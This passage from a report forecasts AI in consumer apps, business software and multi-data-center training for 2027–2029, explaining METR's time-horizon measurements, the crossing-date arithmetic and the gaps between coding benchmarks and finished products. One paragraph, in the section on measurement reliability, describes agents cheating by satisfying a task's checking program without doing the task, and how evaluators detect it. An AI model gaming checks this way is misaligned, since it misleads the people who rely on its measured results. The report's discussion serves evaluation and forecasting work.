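# Forecasts of AI in Consumer Apps, Business Software and Frontier Training Runs, 2027 to 2029

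## What is being forecast, and what counts as arrival

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often place three developments between 2027 and 2029: consumer applications using AI at full scale, AI building or operating complete business software, and developers training their largest models across several data centers at once. Research groups, AI companies, academics and market analysts publish such forecasts. They use different methods and seldom use the same definitions.

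Parts of all three developments had already happened by December 2026, so whether a forecast came early, came true or is still open depends a good deal on its wording and on what its author would accept as arrival. Arrival is the point at which the event counts as having happened under a stated test.

### Training, inference and data centers

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, and training sets their values. Chips run the model on text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. This continues for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a problem correctly.

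Inference is the use of a finished model, including every answer it gives a user. Consumer apps and business software run on inference. The forecast about several data centers concerns training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress to post-training and to using more computing power while a model works out an answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, writes in *AI in 2030* that a model's lifetime inference will probably take about as much computing as its training.

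A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the chips and their power supply, cooling and network. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model whose training Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do 10²⁶ of them.

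A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale to date, so the threshold rises as the largest runs grow. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that by the end of 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

### Three developments, several meanings

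"AI in consumer apps" can mean apps that contain AI, such as a chat assistant or a photo editor with a button that removes the background. It can also mean apps that AI builds, which may not use any AI when they run. The two can spread at very different speeds. A feature added to an app that people already have reaches them at once, whereas a newly built app still has to attract users.

In this report, "full business software" means a complete product that companies run on and pay for, including integrations, security, permissions, upkeep and support. Many forecasts concern existing products with agents inside. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Other forecasts concern AI-built software, for which AI produces most of the code, tests and fixes. *Agentic Software* (2026), for example, describes a stage, dated 2026–2029,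 in which teams of specialized agents divide the work as a human engineering department does, with one agent writing the specification, others writing the code, and others testing it.

In December 2024, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that AI agents could replace business applications. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) reproduces his remarks, in which he describes these applications as databases with rules on top. The rules would move into agents that work across many databases, and he says of the applications that the agent era is "probably where they all collapse." If that happened, a count of AI-built business products might show very little, because companies would be buying fewer products of any kind.

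Customers may also build their own software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) separates three outcomes. The first is creating software that performs a defined task. The second is a viable replacement, which must meet the customer's standard and cost less than buying, even after the customer counts checking, migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. The third is paid substitution, in which the customer cancels a subscription, buys less or documents a decision to build instead. A forecast that "AI will replace business software" could refer to any of these, and most of the impressive public examples show only the first.

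Multi-data-center training is a single training run in which chips in two or more data centers jointly update one model. The data centers may be neighboring buildings, sites within one region, or sites on opposite sides of a continent. Distance matters because the chips must keep exchanging results throughout the run. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart. A manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described them as a network of sites supporting a single job.

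The word "training" is also ambiguous. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a change from a single large job to a mix of workloads, including initial training, later refinement and the generation of synthetic data. A developer could run each of these in a different city and reasonably say that several data centers trained the model. That would be easier than having all the sites update the same model together, and it falls outside the definition used here.

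Some forecasts add that AI itself will conduct the training run, choosing the data, starting the job, and detecting and repairing failures. Whether AI or human engineers manage a run is independent of whether its chips are in one building or spread across a continent.

### Four levels of arrival

Much of the disagreement goes away once a forecast says how far along a development has to be. Four levels are enough for the purpose:

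- **Demonstration.** Someone has shown the thing working, perhaps once and under favorable conditions.
- **Product on sale.** Customers can buy it. For a method of training, this means that a model on the market came out of it.
- **Common use.** It is ordinary practice among the people or companies that the forecast is about.
- **Dependence.** Those people or companies have arranged their work around it and could not easily go back.

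The scheme resembles one from the research organization RAND. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software can spread much faster because a company can deliver it to everyone overnight. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

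As of December 2026, AI in consumer apps was in common use. In February, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Full business software was on sale in the form of products with agents inside, but a whole product that AI made from start to finish, fit for a company to run on, had only been demonstrated. Multi-data-center training had also reached the on-sale stage. SemiAnalysis reported that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, and Google then sold access to the model.

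The placement of business software is the most debatable of the three. In the autumn of 2026, an open-source project called the Craft suite used coding agents to produce twelve applications aimed at products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, in under two weeks of public work. The median readiness for real use in the project's own roadmaps was 50 percent, according to Malo and colleagues. Yet in a McKinsey survey they cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. This suggests that narrow internal tools are further along than complete products, though nobody has measured how much spending was displaced or how well the homemade tools hold up. For consumer apps built by AI, research that Malo and colleagues review found more new applications in software marketplaces without a matching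 rise in total use, which fits the second level better than the third.

### The main kinds of forecast

**Trend extrapolation** takes a quantity with years of measurements and projects its growth forward. Research institutes such as Epoch AI make most of these forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the procedure as measuring how fast the quantity grew, looking into the causes, and assuming that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. The method works best for quantities such as computing power and spending. It cannot give a date for anything that lacks a measured trend or predict a break in a trend.

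In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated when AI would become so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a given kind of human work. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x at the time, that the target was 20x, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to the late spring of 2028.

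**A causal model** tries to represent what drives a trend, so that the growth rate can change. Its inputs are measurements where they exist and the modelers' guesses where they don't. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the history of these models. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and her median forecast for human-level AI was 2050. Tom Davidson and Epoch AI later added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Causal models make their assumptions visible, but changing a single uncertain input can shift the forecast by decades.

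Forecasts from these models can also look wrong within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from a report by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 percent.

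**A scenario** is a story, with dates, about how events could unfold. It rests mainly on its writers' judgment, often supported by models and extrapolations. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known example in this field. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be worth having even when each is improbable.

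**An expert survey** is based on opinions and is usually run by academics or research institutes. Its weakness is that answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Crowd forecasting platforms such as Metaculus partly address this by attaching a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the forecast came true. But a rule that anyone can check tends to describe something narrower than the original idea, and the narrower event usually happens sooner.

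**A company plan** draws on information outsiders cannot see, such as chip orders, construction schedules and unreleased models. But companies also have reasons to sound confident. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that spend most on AI often make the boldest predictions, so their spending is weak confirmation of those predictions.

Plans for buildings are fairly easy to check, but statements about what AI will be able to do often have to be made more specific first. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turns this into a test, under which the prediction has clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do any of several things, among them running AI research virtually without human help. The probability Anthropic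 had in mind is also a guess, because "we expect" suggests better than even odds, while "could", which Anthropic's leaders also used, might mean one in four.

**Market analysts' predictions** come from firms such as Gartner and IDC, which sell advice to buyers and suppliers of technology. The firms use customer surveys, vendor interviews and sales figures, and they usually forecast a percentage for a given year, such as the share of business applications that will contain agents by then. Outsiders rarely see the calculation. The share of products that contain a feature is a poor guide to how many people use it.

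### Median, modal and conditional dates

Two forecasts that use the same definition and evidence can still have different headline years because they report different statistics. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and notes when, in each, AI first conducts a frontier training run without human help. In 30 of these futures, governments or companies deliberately slow AI development.

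| When it happens | All 100 futures | The 70 without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24 | 24 |
| 2028 | 18 | 18 |
| 2029 | 14 | 12 |
| 2030 | 10 | 7 |
| Later or never | 34 | 9 |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027, although the event happens that year in only 24 of the 100 futures. The median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened, falls in 2029, because the event has happened in 42 futures by the end of 2028 and in 56 by the end of 2029. The forecast conditional on no slowdown is based only on the right-hand column, and its median is 2028. So the same person could truthfully answer 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on which of these they report.

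*AI 2027* centered its story on 2027 because that was still the modal year of its lead author, Kokotajlo, although his median had moved to 2028 by the time of publication, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. Several newspapers later compared that modal year with a new model's output at median settings and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares his medians instead. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a smaller change than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

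Scenarios can place events too early for a related reason. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a year's delay, "no delay" is the more likely outcome at every step. An author who always chooses the more likely outcome will therefore write a scenario with no delays, which has only about an 11 percent chance of happening.

A forecast's conditions are easier to miss than whether it gives a mode or a median, and even forecasters sometimes miss them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its published notes implied that they did, while some of its members had been assuming there would be none. It decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues set a similar condition. They expect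 AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown." If governments or companies impose such a slowdown, a later date would not count against the forecast.

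## Turning the growth in task length into dates

Forecasters who extrapolate AI's progress at writing software usually rely on the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Given the current horizon and its doubling time, one can calculate when it would reach a month or a year of work. Forecasters disagree mostly about those two numbers and whether the trend will last.

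Despite the name, a two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long it can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR also compares the AI with a new hire or freelance contractor who comes to the task without background, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

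### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, each with written instructions and a program that checks the result. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

The next step is to find out how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks and relies on an expert's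 estimate instead.

The AI then attempts every task, usually six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, which a research note by METR from March 2026 sets out in full. In a slightly simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

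This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the logarithm of the task length increases. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

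horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour. That tenfold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The same curve would put the model's 99 percent horizon at around 20 seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to use. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

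At the 50 percent horizon, a model consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests.

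The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on the models released up to March 2025, but an exponential trend fitted much better than either.

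### The record from 2025 to late 2026

The original March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasts still use that figure, but newer data have made it outdated.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR then calculated the doubling time again for several periods:

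| Models included | Earlier set of tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196 days are about six and a half months, although METR rounds them to seven. The enlarged task set has no new measurements of models from before 2023, so the first row reuses the old ones. Growth was faster in recent years in both columns, but the differences between the columns come mostly from the choice of tasks. When the tasks changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Such shifts made the trend line steeper, even though the two columns use mostly the same models.

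A month later, Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. In March, Cotra called those forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. That left few tasks hard enough to show where its ability ended, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The newsletter concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16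 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR addressed the problem with a new set of tasks in its next update, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure." In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Some of the new tasks are far longer than the earlier ones, and most of the human times are estimates. METR also tested judgment, and the models did worse than people.

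A doubling time of 3.6 months means that task length grows about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated the same pace from the January data, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and no slowdown had appeared by November.

The November figure can also be used to test the trends that METR published in January. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. At the rates in the table's right-hand column, a year of growth would have raised that to about 19 hours on the trend since 2019, 36 hours on the trend since 2023 and 89 hours on the trend since 2024. If a work week means 40 hours, the trend since 2023 came closest, while the trend since 2019 gave about half the actual figure and the trend since 2024 about twice as much. The charts date each model by its release,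 so if the leading model came out some months before the update, actual growth was a bit faster than this one-year comparison suggests, which fits a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. Still, growth over the whole year was well above the seven-month rate, which makes it hard to explain the acceleration as an accident of early 2026. Cotra's median forecast from January was too low, and her guess in March of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 looks too high.

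### Calculating the crossing dates

If growth continues at a constant rate, the date on which the horizon reaches a target is

date = now + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 4.2 times the current 40 hours, so reaching it takes 2.06 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 7.4 months from late November 2026, or July 2027. The table gives the dates for longer tasks and for slower growth.

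| 50 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Every 3.6 months | Every 129 days | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | August 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | January 2030 | February 2032 |

The 129-day column uses the doubling time since 2023 from Malo and colleagues, whose study of customers who build their own software includes similar projections. They call these projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching", and they list a longer doubling time among the findings that would count against their argument. Their caution makes sense because the formula gives only the date when a model would pass a test, not whether any company would then cancel a subscription.

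For dates in 2028 and 2029, the doubling time matters far more than the exact current horizon. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours instead of 40, every date comes one doubling, or 3.6 months, later, whether the target is a work-month or ten work-years. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on more distant targets. A doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the work-month by seven months, the work-year by 19 months and ten work-years by two and a half years. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, is enough on its own to spread the date for the work-year from July 2028 to May 2029.

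### The same dates at 80 percent success

An AI that fails half the time is little help for many uses. METR finds very similar trends for the 50 and 80 percent horizons, so the same doubling times can be used for both, but the starting point for the 80 percent horizon is lower and less certain. If the ratio between the two horizons is still what it was for Opus 4.6, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about four hours. A steeper success curve, which some of METR's alternative calculations support, would raise the 80 percent horizon to about ten hours.

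| 80 percent horizon | From 4 hours, every 3.6 months | From 4 hours, every seven months | From 10 hours, every 3.6 months | From 10 hours, every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | July 2028 | January 2030 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| Work-year | July 2029 | February 2032 | March 2029 | May 2031 |
| Ten work-years | July 2030 | January 2034 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

Going from 50 to 80 percent success takes seven months to a year at the fast rate and 14 to 23 months at the slow rate.

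The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 projected that agents would handle software projects lasting hours by 2027 to 2028 and projects lasting days by 2030, with a success rate of about 80 percent. The 40 hours from November are a 50 percent horizon, so comparing them with this projection would wrongly suggest that projects lasting days had arrived four years early. The 80 percent horizon was probably between four and ten hours in November 2026, which put tasks lasting hours about a year ahead of the projection. At the fast growth rate, it would reach 24 hours, or three working days, between April and September 2027. At the slow rate, it would do so by the middle of 2028, even starting from four hours. For tasks like METR's, the projection now looks about two years too cautious.

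Task horizons are much shorter for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies with 80 percent horizons for the same models. Naam obtained the 80 percent horizons by extending METR's series with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. These were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports internal horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, which imply benchmark horizons of roughly six to nine hours, in line with the range used above. But Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, so the starting point is very uncertain.

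A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons on internal company work grew as fast as METR's, they would reach any given length 18 months later. Naam argues that the lag is increasing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period for fitting a trend, but the comparison is a good reason not to read the dates in the tables as dates for finished business software.

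### How reliable the measurements are

The human times are one weak point. In its March research note, METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks are listed as that long partly because someone overestimated them, so a model that solves them looks stronger than it is. METR's rough correction for this lowers the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

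METR's use of successful attempts alone has the opposite effect, because a task that some professionals try and fail is probably harder than the times of those who succeed suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The factor of 2.3 would move the date for the work-year in the first table by about four months, and the 10 percent would move it by about two. The check can't rule out that stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong. Testing that requires data that METR has not released.

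The choice of curve affects the estimated horizons more than their trend. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail at easy things. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent horizon. The METR note shows this for Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this change can only raise the model's success rate, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which reduced recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

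According to METR's note, the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in either direction. The effect is largest for the longest tasks, which are scarce. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on those problems.

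Cheating can also distort a measurement. An agent sometimes satisfies the checking program without doing the task as intended. METR searches the attempts for signs of this, partly with language models, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the score. Any case they miss makes the measured horizon too long, and with so few long tasks, a few missed cases could matter. Counting each discovered case as a failure can make the horizon too short, since the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly.

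A separate benchmark supports the idea that growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. That is longer than 3.6 months but clearly shorter than seven. But Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours, has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML.

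### What an hour means on a longer scale

All of this assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is an equally big step for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, and treated the AI systems as the students. This let them estimate how difficult each task is for AI before comparing that difficulty with the task's human time.

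Task difficulty hardly increases with human time between about two and 30 minutes, but outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian built two statistical models that allow for this flat stretch. On data not used to fit them, both models predicted success better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. The estimated horizons changed most for older systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

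They did not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted the ability scores, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. In effect, METR's chart tracks a general ability at software tasks and expresses it in hours by assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. That assumption is good enough for the range METR has tested.

The crossing dates depend on what happens outside that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, as it does between two and 30 minutes, the horizon could jump from a work-month to a work-year with little improvement in the underlying ability. If difficulty climbs more steeply, the horizon would grow more and more slowly even with steady improvement in ability, and might not reach a work-year until years after August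 2028. METR's newer tasks extend the range, but most of their human times are estimates, and errors in those could look like a bend in the line.

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. METR counts only coherent units of work as tasks, so a thousand one-hour math problems in a row remain one-hour tasks. Very few real jobs are a single coherent unit that takes a year. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but month-long software projects divide fairly well, and teams nearly always split up projects that take years. If long projects are mostly made up of pieces that each take a few weeks, Cotra reasons, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces.

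By the formula, the 50 percent horizon passes 80 hours in March 2027. The 80 percent horizon, which starts from four hours, passes it in March 2028. The later date is closer to what "consistently" means, though even 80 percent is a generous reading of the word. Cotra doubts that the division of labor would work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring very long work by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A project of ten work-years that a big team could finish in a few months would then count as a task of a few months.

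## From long tasks to finished software

An agent that could finish a year-long coding task still might not produce software a company could run on. METR's tasks come with written instructions and a program that checks the result. In a real product, somebody has to work out the instructions, and for much of the work no program can check whether the result is good. In 2026, AI did far better at the work a program can check than at the rest.

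### The stages of a complete product

Two invented products show the difference: an app that reminds people to water their houseplants, and a customer database in which a company of 500 people records its contacts, sales and complaints. Both go through much the same stages, but several stages that need little or no work for the app are large projects for the database.

| Stage | Plant-watering app | Customer database | Can a program check it? |
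|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users need | Ask a few friends | Reconcile what sales, support and finance want | No |
| Design | A few screens | Dozens of screens, and a data structure that is costly to change later | Partly |
| Code | Small | Large | Mostly |
| Data migration | None | Years of records from an older system | Partly |
| Integrations | Phone notifications, payments | Email, calendars, accounting, staff logins | Partly |
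| Permissions | Users see their own plants | Rules for who may see or change each record | Yes, once someone has written the rules |
| Security | A little personal data to protect | The whole customer list to protect | Partly |
| Compliance | App-store rules, a privacy notice | Privacy law, contracts, audits | Little |
| Release | Submit it to an app store | Move 500 people over without stopping their work | Partly |
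| Upkeep | New versions of phone software | Changes in every connected system | Partly |
| Support | Answer an occasional email | Agreed response times, and someone who is responsible | Little |

A program can check only part of some tasks. In a data migration, it can confirm that all 80,000 records arrived and that the totals match, but it can't determine which of two addresses for the same customer is right. A program can also try thousands of combinations of user and record to test permissions, but someone must first decide whether a manager in one region may see another region's discounts, and two departments may disagree. Security scanners find known kinds of flaw, but a clean scan doesn't rule out others.

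Coding benchmarks mostly cover the third row. Malo and colleagues also review research on the other rows. On the SaaSBench benchmark, agents still had difficulty configuring and connecting the parts of large business systems. Another study found that AI tools sped up development at first but caused a lasting increase in code complexity, which raises maintenance costs. Better agents may well make implementation cheaper, but Malo and colleagues think researchers still have to measure whether they also lower the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

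### Why it matters whether a program can check the work

Automatic checks help developers train a model because a program can score every attempt and show which ones to reward. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that METR and others consider the density of feedback the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. Feedback is dense when a model gets frequent, clear signals about whether it is succeeding, and coding offers more of it than almost any other work. AI companies also had commercial reasons to focus on coding, since programmers are expensive and better coding agents speed up the companies' own research.

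Checks also help while an agent is working. It can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) attributes most of AI's success on very large projects to this loop. An agent that makes a bad decision usually recovers, because a later test exposes the mistake. Several agents can write tests separately, so an error in one set does less damage.

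Developers can sometimes check a model's answers in training even though an agent can't check them while it works. For example, a developer can train a model to predict experimental results the developer already knows, but an agent facing a new experiment has nothing to check its prediction against. Redwood Research's impression is that AI is much worse at tasks like this than at tasks where the agent can check its own work, and only somewhat worse still at tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If that is right, better training alone won't make agents as good at design or customer interviews as they are at coding. They would also need a way to tell, while they work, whether a design is good.

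### How far agents get on very large projects

Redwood Research tested the loop on two software projects that would each take between three and 30 person-years. A researcher spent one or two hours writing guidance on goals, measurements and tools, then let the agents work almost unaided. The agents appeared to do three to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One resulting program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but fell short in others, with bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

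The researcher did not name the projects, so outsiders can't check the estimate of three to 12 months. Still, the account is careful, comes from someone who expected less, and lists what went wrong. The code was poor. The agents tended to stop before attempting any serious improvement, chose poor priorities and had to be reminded to clean up, although this was already in their instructions. Someone giving 15 minutes of advice a day could probably have prevented many of these mistakes, because they were often obvious even to a person who barely knew the project.

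Redwood Research also warns that some software is hard to build by repeated small fixes, including programs that depend on clever algorithms and systems that run on many machines at once, as large business systems often do. On a research problem that was already well optimized, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

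Agents did especially well at writing a replacement for an existing program. An agent can answer nearly every question about what the new program should do by running both programs and comparing the results. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark gives an agent a program it can run, but not the source code, and the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. A high score is strong evidence of coding ability but no evidence that the agent can find out what users need, because the people who made the original had already done that.

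The same goes for the clones of well-known products from the autumn of 2026. In October, the news site 404 Media reported on mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. The best documented case is the Craft suite. Malo and colleagues describe its applications as early versions whose completeness and reliability nobody has verified.

A "mostly functional" program can still have serious faults. A word processor that handles most documents correctly might ruin an old contract full of footnotes and tracked changes, and an office can't tell in advance which documents it will damage. The description also doesn't cover security, support, or whether anyone will keep updating the program. Copying a famous program doesn't show that AI could have designed it, and the models had probably seen code for many of the same functions in training, because open-source office programs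 and image editors have existed for decades.

An incomplete clone can still be useful. Malo and colleagues describe an organization that pays for a professional image editor but uses it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A tool that did those three things well could replace the editor for that customer. Their search found 575 potential open-source alternatives to selected commercial products, although they had not yet confirmed that all of them do the same job.

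Building from a description better tests whether AI can make something new. In Vibe Code Bench, one of the measures Malo and colleagues use, a model receives a short specification and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build a web application in a prepared environment. An automated user then clicks through the application, which earns credit for a test if at least 90 percent of the steps succeed. A ten-step purchase could therefore pass even if the final payment step failed. The score measures how many of the tested functions work, and Malo and colleagues caution against treating it as a count of complete applications.

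### What happens when people judge the result

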